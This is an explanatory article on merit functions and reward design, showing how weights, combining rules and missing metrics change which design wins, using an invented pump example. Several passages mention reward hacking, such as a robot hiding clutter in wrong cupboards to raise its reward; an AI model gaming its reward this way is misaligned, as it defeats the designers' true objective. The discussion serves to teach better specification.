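# Combining several design requirements into one reward: merit functions, trade-off weights and how they fail

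## What a merit function is

A merit function is a formula that turns the measured or simulated properties of a design into one number, so that an automated search can compare designs. Engineers use merit functions to shape lenses, aircraft wings and the magnetic coils of fusion devices. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the formula is called the reward; in evolutionary search, it is called the fitness function. The search has no other information about what the designers want, so a requirement they leave out has no influence on the result, and one they give too little weight has too little influence.

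A metric is one measured or simulated property of a design, such as its mass or the noise it makes. Most requirements set an acceptance threshold for a metric, which is a value it must reach or must not exceed. Doing well on one metric does not make up for missing the threshold on another, so a pump that is too loud for the room is unacceptable however little it weighs. But the search for a design runs on a single number, so someone has to write a formula, called a merit function, that combines these separate tests.

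### Why a search needs one number

A search procedure is any method that proposes designs or behaviours and keeps those with higher merit. Examples include numerical optimisation, evolutionary search, reinforcement learning and searches driven by a language model. These methods generate candidates differently, but each must repeatedly decide whether a new candidate is better than the old one. This is easy with one metric, but with two, a candidate can be lighter and also louder, and someone must decide how many grams are worth a decibel before the designs can be ranked. The textbook *Engineering Design Optimization* (2022) therefore states that an objective function, its term for the quantity that ranks designs, must be a scalar, meaning a single number that a computer can calculate for any design.

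*Agentic Stage-One Stellarator Optimization* (2026) requires seven tests for a stellarator, a fusion device that confines hot plasma in a twisted magnetic field. The tests include limits on the error in the field's symmetry, on the force error and on how sharply the plasma surface may curve. A design may break some of these limits during optimization, but it must pass all seven tests by the end. A separate quality score then determines which of the passing designs is best.

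A merit function could simply be the verdict, one for a pass and zero for a fail. *ConStellaration* (2025), a set of test problems for stellarator design, comes close to this. Its score for single-objective problems is zero unless the design meets every threshold to within a small tolerance, and only then does it reflect how good the design is. This works well as a final grade but is nearly useless for guiding the start of a search. A design that misses one threshold by two per cent and a design that misses all of them by half both get zero, so the search has no basis for choosing between them. *CoilStellaration* (2026), a benchmark for stellarator coils, uses a softer score. It measures how much a design violates each requirement, counting a satisfied requirement as zero violation, and converts each violation into a score between 0 and 1 that falls smoothly as the violation grows, so near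 misses score higher than large ones.

Combining the requirements into one number is not strictly necessary. *EngiBench* (Felten, Apaza and colleagues, 2025), a library of engineering design problems, allows a solution to be a single best design, a varied set of nearly best ones, or a Pareto set. The last relies on the Pareto front, which consists of the designs for which no other available design is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. Searching for the front can postpone weighing grams against decibels, but someone must still weigh them to choose the one pump the workshop will build.

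### Where the practice comes from

Lens designers met the problem early. A modest lens has a dozen or two adjustable numbers (curvatures, spacings, types of glass), and past the simplest approximation no formula gives their best values. Before computers, according to the draft textbook chapter *Lens optimization*, designers traced light rays by hand with trigonometric and logarithm tables, perhaps a few rays a day, and relied on trained intuition to choose which curvature to change next. A computer can trace the rays, but it has no such intuition, and a written formula has to take its place. In simplified form the chapter's version is

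$$\Phi = \sum_i w_i \,(\text{distance by which ray } i \text{ misses its target})^2 + \text{penalties}.$$

The sum runs over rays from different parts of the scene, in different colours, through different parts of the lens. The factors $w_i$ are trade-off weights, which set how much improvement in one place makes up for a loss in another. The combining rule is the form of the formula, here a weighted sum of squares with penalties added. The penalties are needed because a lens designed only to minimise blur might be three metres long, have the wrong focal length, or have an edge of negative thickness, which is impossible to make.

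Doyle gave much the same definition in a Los Alamos report on automatic lens design from the days of the IBM Stretch computer. Doyle's merit function is the sum of the squared errors, so a smaller total means a better lens. *Automatic Lens Design*, a chapter of the textbook *Modern Lens Design*, concedes that this is really a defect function but keeps the customary name. The sign is only a convention, since minimising a defect is the same as maximising its negative. For the pump below, a higher merit means a better design. Rayces and Rosete-Aguilar (2002) wrote cautiously in *Critical view of three lens design methods* that one can "ideally" reduce a lens's whole set of performance measures to a single merit function.

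Reinforcement learning uses the same device, but the search adjusts behaviour instead of curvatures, and the program learns to collect as much numerical reward as it can over time. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a household robot that earns reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. The reward often has several parts. In the driving example in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, by Shi and Knox (2026), the designers want short trips, low cost, few collisions and comfortable passengers. The reward is a weighted sum of quantities that stand for these goals, such as trip duration in seconds and peak acceleration. Shi and Knox also report that even experts mostly design rewards by trial and error.

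### The narrower sense in numerical optimisation

Specialists in numerical optimisation use "merit function" for something more particular. Their problems have one objective $f$ to minimise, say cost, and a list of constraints. Suppose the next step of an algorithm would lower the cost and break a constraint further. Should the algorithm take it? One common answer in the textbook chapter *Fundamentals of Algorithms for Nonlinear Constrained Optimization* is to add the violations to the cost. For constraints of the form $c_i(x) \ge 0$ the formula is

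$$\phi(x;\mu) = f(x) + \mu \sum_i \max(0,\,-c_i(x)).$$

A satisfied constraint adds nothing to the sum, and a broken one adds the amount by which the design breaks it. The penalty parameter $\mu$ sets how heavily violations count, so it is a trade-off weight. Under certain assumptions, every local solution of the constrained problem is also a local minimum of $\phi$ when $\mu$ is above a critical value, a useful property that the chapter calls exactness. The critical value depends on the solution, which is not known in advance, so practical algorithms adjust $\mu$ as they run.

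Gould, Loh and Robinson (2013), in *A Filter Method with Unified Step Computation for Nonlinear Optimization*, describe the dependence on this weight as a potential weakness of merit functions and part of the reason researchers developed filters. A filter stores pairs of separate values for cost and total violation and, in its basic form, accepts a new point unless some stored pair is at least as good on both. This avoids having to estimate a penalty parameter, an advantage that *On the Practical Implementation of a Sequential Quadratic Programming Algorithm* (2026) still cites. However, Gould and colleagues observed that every filter method with a known proof of convergence lets the two quantities influence each other slightly in the test for accepting a step.

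In the broad sense, a merit function is any formula that turns a design's metrics into the number that the search maximises, whether or not the formula separates an objective from constraints.

### An invented pump

The pump in this example and all its figures are invented. A team wants a portable pump that moves at least 10 litres of water a minute, makes at most 60 decibels of noise and weighs at most 2.0 kilograms. The team has four candidate designs.

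| Invented design | Flow (L/min) | Noise (dB) | Mass (kg) | Wall thickness (mm) | Flow margin | Noise margin | Mass margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 58 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.033 | 0.05 |
| B | 20 | 75 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.00 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 9.5 | 50 | 1.2 | 2.0 | −0.05 | 0.167 | 0.40 |
| D | 11.5 | 57 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The margin is how far a metric lies on the good side of its threshold, as a fraction of the threshold. For flow, where more is better, the margin is the value minus the threshold, divided by the threshold, so design A's flow margin is (11 − 10) / 10 = 0.10. For noise and mass, where less is better, it is the threshold minus the value, divided by the threshold, so A's noise margin is (60 − 58) / 60 = 0.033 and its mass margin is (2.0 − 1.9) / 2.0 = 0.05. A negative margin means that the design fails the test. The size of a negative margin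 is the shortfall, and a design that meets the threshold has a shortfall of zero. Design B's noise margin is (60 − 75) / 60 = −0.25, so its noise shortfall is 0.25.

The division removes the units, so a formula can combine margins for requirements measured in litres per minute and in kilograms. Other scalings also remove units. The coil-design software in *A proof-of-concept for automated AI-driven stellarator coil optimization with in-the-loop finite-element calculations* (2026), for instance, starts from weights that make every term dimensionless.

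The designers want A, a pump that clears each threshold by a little. B is too loud and C moves too little water. D clears all three thresholds by more than A does, but its wall is a fifth of a millimetre thick and would crack in use. The table includes wall thickness, but the specification at first does not. The specification consists of the metrics, thresholds, combining rule and weights that the designers give to the search.

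The true objective is what the designers want, whether or not anyone has written it down. Here it is a pump that people can carry, put up with and rely on. The number computed from three margins is a proxy, which the search maximises instead because it can be measured. The two normally differ somewhat. Shi and Knox point out that a goal such as passenger comfort typically can't be measured directly, so the reward has to use something that can. Measuring by simulation adds a further gap, because in the general design problem that Felten and colleagues set out, the simulated objective only approximates the true one. Researchers call it reward hacking when a search increases merit in a way that makes the result worse by the true objective. For example, the household robot of Dharna and colleagues could hide things in the wrong cupboards if it were rewarded for reducing visible clutter.

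### A wrong weight, a wrong rule, a missing metric

A specification can go wrong in several places, and each needs a different kind of repair. Suppose the merit of the invented pump is its flow margin minus a penalty, where the penalty is a weight times the sum of the shortfalls. With a weight of 1, B's large flow margin outweighs the penalty for its noise, and B beats A by 0.75 to 0.10. With any weight above 3.6, A beats B. The weight of 1 is an example of a wrong weight, because the formula works and only that number is too small.

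Suppose instead that the merit is a weighted sum of the three margins, positive and negative alike. To put A ahead of B, the noise margin must weigh more than three times as much as the flow margin. To put A ahead of C, it must weigh less than about 1.1 times as much. No set of weights satisfies both conditions, so tuning the weights will never select A. The combining rule is wrong because it lets a surplus on one test offset a failure on another, which acceptance does not allow. For this reason, *CoilStellaration* does not use a plain average as its main score. The benchmark has four metrics, and a design can average 0.8 by scoring well on three of them and very badly on the fourth.

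Design D beats A on flow, noise and mass, so any merit function that rises with each margin will rank D above A, regardless of its weights or form. On those three metrics, the Pareto front of the four designs contains B, C and D but not A. The only fix is to add the missing metric, wall thickness, with a threshold.

Such omissions are easy to make because the missing requirement is often one that no human designer would think of breaking. *Engineering Design Optimization* gives an example similar to the pump. Anyone minimising the weight of a structure has to set a lower bound on its thickness, or the optimiser will arrive at negative thicknesses, which yield negative weight. Doyle had the same complaint about an earlier lens program at Los Alamos, which did nothing to steer the computation away from lenses that no workshop could make, such as those in which the spacing between two surfaces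 had changed sign.

B's flaw is also easier to find than D's. B breaks a threshold that the team wrote down, so anyone who compares it with the list will catch it, even if the merit function ranked it first. D passes everything on the list, so to catch it someone has to build the pump and run it, or know what water pressure does to a wall 0.2 millimetres thick.

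## Turning requirements into measurable terms

The invented pump's specification omitted wall thickness because the team wrote down only the three requirements that came to mind. A more careful team asks why each requirement matters and finds something measurable for each answer. It then separates the tests a design must pass from the qualities the team would like more of. It also sets units, scales and thresholds, and specifies whether higher or lower values are better.

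### Asking why

In *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney divides a decision into deciding what you want and then working out how to get it. He argues that most people start with the available options. To find out what they want, he suggests they list their objectives and ask why they care about each one. A means objective matters only because it helps achieve something else, while a fundamental objective matters in itself.

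In a column for oil and gas engineers, Keeney follows one chain of answers for a pipeline. Following authorised safety procedures helps ensure sound construction, which reduces accidents in operation and therefore deaths and environmental damage. The chain stops there because avoiding deaths needs no further reason. Fewer accidents also keep the pipeline running, which lowers repair costs and raises revenue, so one means objective can serve several fundamental ones.

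Repeatedly asking why an objective matters would eventually lead to something like human happiness, which is too broad to guide the design of a pump. According to a chapter-by-chapter summary of *Value-Focused Thinking*, objectives should be chosen so that the available choices include every action that could affect them. A farmer's harvest depends on the weather and the well, not just the pump, so the pump team's broadest objective is to move enough water.

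First lists of objectives also tend to be short. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to list their objectives in choosing a business school, then to tick the relevant ones on a prepared list of 28. The 62 students who completed the task correctly ticked 13.6 on average, of which 7.6 were missing from their own lists. Ticking a box is easy, so this count may exaggerate the problem, but the students also ranked what they had ticked, and 71 per cent had left at least one of their top five off their own list. The participants were students rather than engineers writing a specification, though Bond and colleagues report similar results from a case study of executives at a technology firm. Keeney recommends that each person write a list alone before the group meets, because people in a discussion anchor on one another's ideas.

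### From objectives to outcomes

The first step of Shi and Knox's proposed reward-design process draws on Keeney. In their driving example, the designers start with wishes such as avoiding traffic, avoiding tolls and driving smoothly. They ask why each wish matters and arrive at the fundamental objectives of short trips, low cost, few collisions and comfortable passengers. They then choose one or more measurable proxies for each objective, such as a satisfaction score for comfort. Shi and Knox call these proxies outcome variables.

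The example measures collisions by peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), which is only a rough proxy. A car that brakes hard to avoid a pedestrian has a high peak acceleration but no collision, so the reward would penalize a good decision.

Shi and Knox suggest remedies for three common difficulties. If an objective has no measurable stand-in, designers should break it into more concrete parts. If they can't observe an outcome during training, they can use one of its causes instead. If the search could exploit a single stand-in, they should add others, so that doing well on all of them requires something close to the behaviour they want. However, using several stand-ins for one objective can result in counting it several times.

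In *GO4RES*, Chan, Zilberman and Cheng organise the same work as a tree of goals. In their example, a rover learns to park itself, and they split the overall goal into smaller goals until a sensor can measure each one. For instance, a camera measures the rover's angle to the painted lines, and a satellite positioning unit measures its distance from the centre of the space. A developer can use the tree to trace every term in the final formula back to the goal it serves.

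### Tests, preferences and scales

Some outcomes only need to be good enough, such as compliance with the chip design rules described in *Physics-informed generative AI for semiconductor manufacturing* (2026), while others are worth improving without limit. *Beyond Statistical Similarity* (Regenwetter, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) likewise separates meeting constraints from performing well when evaluating machine-generated designs.

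The team can sort the pump's requirements by asking whether it would give anything up to improve on each threshold. If nobody in the building would notice the difference between 55 and 58 decibels, noise is only a pass/fail test. Mass has a threshold of 2.0 kilograms, but lighter is still better below it because every gram removed makes the pump easier to carry.

Dividing by the threshold removes the units from the pump's margins, whereas Chan and colleagues scale every measurement to lie between 0 and 1. Each metre is worth 0.2 if that scale covers 5 metres but only 0.02 if it covers 50, so changing the range has the same effect as changing a trade-off weight.

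Dividing by the threshold can also mislead when the unit is logarithmic, as decibels are. Each increase of 10 decibels multiplies sound intensity by ten, so design B, at 75 decibels, has a noise shortfall of only 0.25 even though its sound is about 32 times as intense as the limit allows. A team that cares about intensity should convert decibels to intensity before computing a margin.

Mistakes about direction arise when a formula combines quantities to maximise with quantities to minimise. The rover's formula is meant to be minimised, so Chan and colleagues turn each scaled distance *d* into a penalty for closeness, 1 − *d*. To keep the rover away from the nearest object, they take the smaller of two weighted penalties, one from a laser scanner and one from radar, but the smaller penalty tends to come from the sensor that detects more room. Suppose that fog blinds the scanner, which reads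 0.8, while the radar detects an obstacle at 0.1. With the weights in their example, 0.3 for the scanner and 1 for the radar, the penalties are 0.06 and 0.9. The formula uses 0.06, so the obstacle has almost no effect. Taking the larger penalty would have served their stated purpose.

### Choosing a small set of terms

By now the team may have more candidate terms than it can practically measure, some of them overlapping. The second step of Shi and Knox's method selects a lower-cost subset. The designers draw a graph without loops, with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. They give every variable a cost, such as the cost of measuring it, and mark the outcomes that the reward must account for. A selection covers a variable if it includes that variable, or if the variable has causes in the graph and the selection covers all of them. The goal is to cover every marked outcome at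 the lowest total cost.

Suppose the pump team wants to account for noise and bearing wear. In this invented graph, both depend on vibration, which depends on motor speed and rotor imbalance. The costs are 4 for noise, 5 for wear, 3 for vibration, 1 for speed and 6 for imbalance.

| Selected terms (invented) | Cost | Covers noise and wear? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, wear | 9 | Yes |
| Speed, imbalance | 7 | Yes |
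| Vibration | 3 | Yes |
| Speed | 1 | No, because imbalance also causes vibration |

Vibration alone is the cheapest valid choice. For larger graphs, Shi and Knox prove that a selection is valid exactly when it blocks every path from a root cause to a marked outcome. Finding the cheapest valid selection is then the same problem as finding the cheapest set of pipes to close so that no water crosses a network, which standard algorithms solve efficiently.

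If the motor also whines, speed affects noise directly as well as through vibration, so the graph needs an arrow from speed to noise. Vibration alone no longer accounts for all of the motor's effect on noise, and the lowest-cost valid choice becomes vibration and speed, with a total of 4. If the team doesn't know about the whine, the method still returns vibration alone, and the search can choose a faster, whinier motor with no loss of merit.

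The method therefore depends on knowing the causal links, which Shi and Knox assume designers can determine. For cases where links or costs are unclear, they offer a rougher procedure that starts from the designers' selection and replaces expensive terms with cheaper causes. Even with a correct graph, noise might rise slowly with vibration at first and then steeply, and a reward that multiplies vibration by a weight would misjudge it. The acceptance test also sets its limit in decibels, so the team needs a noise figure anyway.

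Shi and Knox intend their process for people who are not experts in reinforcement learning. They provide definitions, proofs and algorithms but report no experiments or user tests, so it is unknown whether non-experts can draw a usable graph. A third step fits the weights by asking people to choose between pairs of outcomes, and it depends on the terms selected here.

### Counting one concern twice

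Keeney warns against scoring means objectives alongside the fundamental objectives they serve, because that counts the same concern twice. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reward that penalises both collisions and the cost of repairing the car. Both penalties include the damage a collision does to the car, although each also covers something the other doesn't, such as injuries to people in the first and ordinary wear in the second.

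If a reward includes repair costs in both its collision penalty and its repair penalty, it counts damage to the car twice, which can reverse a choice. Suppose a car must choose between two collisions. The first does $4,000 of damage to the car and $3,000 of harm to others. The second does $2,000 of damage to the car and $6,000 of harm to others. The first is better, because its total is $7,000 rather than $8,000. With the double counting, the totals become $11,000 and $10,000, and the car chooses the collision that does more harm to others. Knox and colleagues suggest taking repair costs out of the collision penalty and leaving them in the repair penalty.

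Two metrics can be correlated without measuring the same thing. Heavier pumps may tend to move more water, but the team cares about mass and flow for different reasons. To check whether two metrics overlap, the team can imagine holding one fixed and ask whether it would still care about the other. The pump team might not care about vibration if noise and bearing life were fixed. A separate vibration term would then only add weight to noise and wear.

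### Rewarding the method instead of the result

If designers reward the method they think works best, instead of the result they want, a worse design can score higher. Suppose the pump team believes that slow motors are quiet and adds a term for low speed. One pump runs at 2,000 revolutions a minute and produces 59 decibels of noise. Another runs at 3,000 in a padded housing and produces 55. On noise margin alone, the padded pump scores 0.083 and the slow pump 0.017. If the new term measures how far the speed is below 3,000, divided by 3,000, it adds 0.333 to the slow pump's score and nothing to the padded pump's. The slow pump then wins by 0.350 to 0.083, although it is louder.

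Knox and colleagues looked for such terms in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and confidently identified them in 13. The rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, to overtake, or to avoid changing lanes, even though a lane change is sometimes the safest response to an unpredictable driver. They acknowledge that the classification involves judgement, but one of the publications itself reported that its simulated racing cars took poor lines partly because the reward kept them near the middle of the track.

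Designers add these terms because a car that earns a reward only on arrival may drive for a long time before it learns anything, and hints along the way can speed up learning. Researchers call this reward shaping, and some forms of it provably leave the best behaviour unchanged. Knox and colleagues advise designers to use those forms and to write the hints separately from the reward for outcomes. None of the eight publications with shaped rewards that they examined in detail described doing so.

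The advice partly conflicts with the graph method, which Knox also helped develop. Replacing noise with its causes can put motor speed into the reward, which is how the louder pump scored higher. Shi and Knox's requirement to cover all the causes gives some protection because a complete graph would include the padding. But a team that is unsure of its graph has good reason to measure the noise itself, even though that costs more.

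### Where thresholds come from

Thresholds can come from laws and standards, customers' needs or the capabilities of test equipment. The invented pump's 60-decibel threshold might come from a building's noise rules, and its 2.0-kilogram threshold from watching people carry pumps. If a leak test cannot detect leaks below one millilitre an hour, engineers cannot use it to enforce a threshold of half a millilitre an hour.

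A design has to satisfy the regulator, but the regulator's metric may be a poor measure of the underlying aim. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, Keeney observes that people who draft air pollution standards usually focus on parts per million, while the public cares about health, visibility and jobs. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report miles per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues point out that safety drivers who intervene readily can make this figure worse while preventing collisions.

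The threshold in the specification should usually be stricter than the one in the acceptance test, because the search relies on predictions, while the test measures a finished pump. Suppose the noise simulation has a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.8 decibels and the sound meter has a typical error of 0.6 decibels. If the errors are independent, average zero and follow a bell curve, the combined error has a standard deviation of √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1 decibel. If the test limit is 60 decibels, a pump with a predicted noise of 60 decibels has an even chance of failing. At a predicted 58 decibels, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. The real failure rate may be higher, since a search tends to favour designs whose noise the simulation underestimates.

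Design A meets a specification limit of 58 decibels with no margin. It would fail a limit of 57, so a team that sets the limit too cautiously can rule out the only pump it wants.

### Requirements that nobody states

Human designers take manufacturability for granted, like the pump's wall thickness, and so rarely write it down as a requirement. In *Deep Generative Models in Engineering Design*, Regenwetter, Heyrani Nobari and Ahmed (2021) reviewed 63 papers on models that learn from existing designs and generate new ones. They observed that most of the papers did not model manufacturability, though the review gives no exact count. Part of the difficulty is the form of the models' output. There is no clear way to translate an image of a bracket into workshop instructions, and many generated 3D shapes can realistically be made only with a 3D printer.

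More recent papers describe a similar gap. *McGAN* (2024), which builds manufacturing rules into a generative model, says that research on generative design for manufacturing is scarce. *PhysicsBench* (2026), a benchmark for engineering models, reports that researchers rarely evaluate generative models on industrial geometry under real manufacturability constraints. These are judgments about the literature, not counts, so they do not show what share of current systems ignores manufacturing.

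People who use the tools make the same omission. *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (2025) describes mechanical designers using Autodesk's generative design software for the first time. They knew the task and ordinary design software, yet often failed to produce a feasible part. Common mistakes in designing an engine bracket included incomplete descriptions of the loads, the space that other parts occupy, and the materials and manufacturing options. Selecting a manufacturing process in the software may not be enough. *Exploring generative design AI tools for astronomical instrumentation* (2026) reports more than 80 generated designs for a small satellite's frame under several manufacturing constraints, but leaves to future work the features that would make the parts easier to manufacture and measure.

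One of Keeney's prompts, asking what is good or bad about a real or hypothetical alternative, can reveal these requirements. A team that imagines an otherwise ordinary pump at half the weight will soon ask where the material was removed. It can then add a minimum wall thickness to the specification, say 1.0 millimetre. Design A passes at 2.0 millimetres and D fails at 0.2.

It can also prevent the search from describing a pump with a thinner wall. *STAMP* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for pressed sheet panels such as the inner panel of a car bonnet. Its method describes a panel by one surface height at each point on a grid and sets the nominal thickness separately. Such a surface cannot fold back under itself, so it has none of the undercuts that would obstruct a forming tool. Every panel the method generates therefore has the set nominal thickness and no undercuts,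 without a penalty in the merit function. A real sheet can still thin or wrinkle in the press, so a team would also need to predict those effects and set thresholds for them.

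## Choosing the rule that combines the terms

Once the pump team has its metrics and thresholds, it needs a formula that combines the three margins into one merit. Different formulas can favour different pumps, even when the margins are the same. In the formulas below, $m_i$ is a design's margin on test $i$, and $s_i = \max(0, -m_i)$ is its shortfall.

| Rule, applied to the invented pumps | A | B | C | D | Selected |
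|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.183 | 1.00 | 0.517 | 0.45 | B |
| Flow margin minus 4 × total shortfall | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.25 | 0.15 | D |
| Pass-or-fail gate, then flow margin | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | D |
| Desirability (geometric mean) | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 | D |
| Smallest margin | 0.033 | −0.25 | −0.05 | 0.05 | D |
| Priority order with thresholds | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 1st | D |
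| Flow margin plus 2.52 × noise margin (Lagrange multiplier) | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.28 | B and C tie |

Five of the rules select D, whose wall would crack, because none of the formulas includes wall thickness. If the team adds the minimum thickness of 1.0 millimetre, the same five rules select A.

### Weighted sums

The simplest rule multiplies each margin by a weight and adds the results:

$$M = \sum_i w_i m_i.$$

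A weighted sum assumes that a given gain on one metric always makes up for the same loss on another, however bad the other already is. With equal weights, B scores 1.00 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.00 and C scores 0.517, so the two pumps that fail a test rank above the two that pass. B's doubled flow adds 1.00 to its score, while its 15 extra decibels subtract only 0.25.

A weighted sum suits quantities that trade off at a fixed rate. If the team wanted the lowest total cost, it could add the purchase price to the electricity bill, since a pound saved on either is worth the same.

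Changing the weights cannot give A or D the highest score. A hypothetical blend of 20 per cent of B's margins and 80 per cent of C's has margins of 0.16 for flow, 0.083 for noise and 0.37 for mass, all larger than A's and D's. The blend therefore scores higher than both under any non-negative weights that are not all zero. Its merit is a weighted average of B's and C's, so at least one of B and C must score as high as the blend or higher, and therefore beat both A and D.

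Das and Dennis (1997) explained the geometry in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives for Pareto Set Generation in Multicriteria Optimization Problems*. If each pump is plotted with its flow margin on the horizontal axis and its noise margin on the vertical axis, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope is set by the weights. As the line slides towards higher merit, the last pump it touches is the winner. D lies below the line from B to C. At D's flow margin of 0.15, that line passes through a noise margin of 0.087, and D has only 0.05. Whatever its slope, the sliding line passes D before it has passed both B and C, so D never wins.

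D is still on the Pareto front. Weighted sums can reach every part of a front only if the front bulges outwards. Making D slightly quieter, at 54 decibels instead of 57, would raise its noise margin to 0.10, and weights of 1 for flow, 2.7 for noise and 0 for mass would then select it.

Das and Dennis also explained why evenly spaced weights often produce designs bunched together at a few places on the front. Each set of weights leads to a point where the front has a particular slope, and evenly spaced weights don't generally give evenly spaced points. A team that tries ten sets of weights and gets only two kinds of pump can't conclude that only those two are worth having.

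### Penalties and gates

If the team wants more of one quality and needs the others only to be good enough, it can reward that quality and subtract a penalty for failures:

$$M = f - \mu \sum_i s_i.$$

Here $f$ is the quality to improve, in this case the flow margin, and $\mu$ is the penalty weight. Being quieter or lighter than required adds nothing to the reward, so it can't offset a failure. Surplus flow still can if $\mu$ is small. With the earlier weight of 1, B still leads. With a weight of 4, B's reward falls to 1.00 − 4 × 0.25 = 0 and D leads with 0.15. Any weight above 3.4 selects D.

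The penalty also guides the search, because each decibel taken off B raises its merit even while B is still too loud. The rule is therefore a good choice when most early candidates fail and the simulation can measure by how much.

A gate makes failure absolute:

$$M = \begin{cases} f & \text{if every } s_i = 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

D scores 0.15, A scores 0.10, and B scores 0 regardless of its flow. But like the *ConStellaration* score, a gate gives the search no direction while every candidate fails. If a new housing cut B's noise from 75 to 61 decibels, B would still score 0.

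Each added test makes passing candidates rarer. If a design problem has seven independent tests and a random candidate has a one-in-ten chance of passing each, only one candidate in ten million will pass them all. At one second per simulation, a random search would take about 116 days, on average, to find the first one.

A simple repair is to score each failing design as minus its total shortfall and each passing design as $f$. As long as $f$ is never negative for a passing design, every passing design still outranks every failing one. The order becomes D (0.15), A (0.10), C (−0.05) and B (−0.25), and the quieter housing now raises B's score. A plain gate is enough if the search starts from a design that already passes.

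### Desirability scores

Another approach scores each metric from 0, for unacceptable, to 1, for as good as anyone could use, and then multiplies the scores. Harrington proposed it for industrial quality in *The Desirability Function* (1965). Derringer and Suich (1980) gave it a more flexible form in *Simultaneous Optimization of Several Response Variables*. For a metric $y$ where more is better, with threshold $L$ and target $T$, their score is

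$$d = \begin{cases} 0 & y \le L,\\ \left(\dfrac{y-L}{T-L}\right)^{r} & L < y < T,\\ 1 & y \ge T, \end{cases} \qquad M = (d_1 d_2 \cdots d_n)^{1/n}.$$

The exponent $r$ sets the curvature of the scoring scale. When $r$ is above 1, a design has to come close to the target to score well. The merit $M$ is the geometric mean of the scores.

Suppose the pump team sets targets of 20 litres a minute, 50 decibels and 1.0 kilogram, and uses $r = 1$. D scores 0.15 for flow, 0.3 for noise and 0.5 for mass, and the cube root of their product is 0.28. A scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives 0.13. B scores 0 for noise and C scores 0 for flow, so both of their products are zero. An ordinary average of the same scores would rank C first with 0.60.

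Above the thresholds, the rule still allows trade-offs, but it measures changes in scores as ratios. Doubling one score makes up for halving another, so raising a weak score from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as raising a strong one from 0.4 to 0.8. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, uses the same formula under its name in economics, the Bernoulli-Nash function, and notes that it is scale invariant. Doubling every pump's flow score, for instance, would not change the ranking.

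Moving the zero, however, does change the ranking. If the team starts the noise scale at 80 decibels instead of 60, B's noise score becomes 0.17 and its merit 0.44, ahead of D's 0.39. The zero therefore has to sit at the acceptance threshold. But then B and C both score exactly 0, so, as with the gate, the scores don't distinguish a near miss from a bad one. Harrington's original curves approach zero without reaching it, which gives the search some guidance toward better designs but also lets a failing design keep a small positive score.

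Desirability suits a team that can name the worst value it would accept and the best value it could use. The choice of targets affects the trade-off, so a team that chooses 1.0 kilogram over 0.5 without a good reason sets that trade-off by accident.

### The smallest margin

A design passes every test exactly when its smallest margin is at least zero. The merit can therefore be that margin:

$$M = \min_i m_i.$$

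D scores 0.05, A 0.033, C −0.05 and B −0.25. Unlike a gate, the rule gives failing designs different scores. It also doesn't need a weight large enough to outweigh a surplus, as a penalty does. It suits a team that wants designs to pass every test with room to spare, perhaps because the finished pumps will vary.

The drawback is that only one metric counts at a time. If D lost half a kilogram, its merit would stay at 0.05, because noise alone determines it. Williams warns that the rule can be too conservative and may miss good trade-offs.

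The rule also depends on the scales being comparable. A noise margin of 0.05 and a flow margin of 0.05 count as equally tight only because the team divided each by its threshold. If the team measured noise as sound intensity, D's noise margin would be 0.50 and flow, at 0.15, would become its smallest margin. The search would then work on moving more water instead of making less noise.

### Priority orders

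A strict priority (lexicographic) order ranks designs by the most important metric and uses the next one only to break ties. Exact ties are rare, so the first metric usually decides the ranking. B wins if flow comes first, and C wins if noise or mass does. With flow first, a pump that moved 20.1 litres a minute would beat one that moved 20.0, however loud it was.

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998) studied reinforcement learning under fixed orderings of several criteria in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*. Later thresholded versions treat all values above a threshold as equal, which creates ties that the next criterion can break. For the pump, the search could compare the flow shortfall first, then the noise shortfall, and then the weight. A and D have no shortfall in flow or noise, so D wins because it weighs 1.5 kilograms and A weighs 1.9. B comes third because it meets the flow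 threshold and C does not.

If the team puts noise ahead of flow, C overtakes B, but D and A stay where they are. The order of the thresholded tests affects only the ranking of designs that fail one. That ranking still matters during the search. With flow first, a pump 15 decibels over the limit outranks one that misses the flow threshold by half a litre, so the search may concentrate on the wrong designs. A priority order suits requirements that clearly differ in importance, such as a limit that protects people and a preference about colour.

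### Constraints with multipliers

Constrained optimisation keeps the objective and the tests apart. It maximises $f$ subject to every $m_i \ge 0$. With four pumps, anyone can strike out the two that fail and pick D. With millions of possible designs, a common method puts the tests back into the formula with weights that change during the search:

$$M = f + \sum_i \lambda_i m_i, \qquad \lambda_i \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda_i - \eta\, m_i).$$

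The weights $\lambda_i$ are called Lagrange multipliers, and $\eta$ sets how fast they change. The multiplier for a test grows while a design fails that test and shrinks when a design passes with room to spare, so the team no longer has to guess the weights. In a smooth problem, each final multiplier also shows roughly how much $f$ would gain if the team relaxed the corresponding threshold a little.

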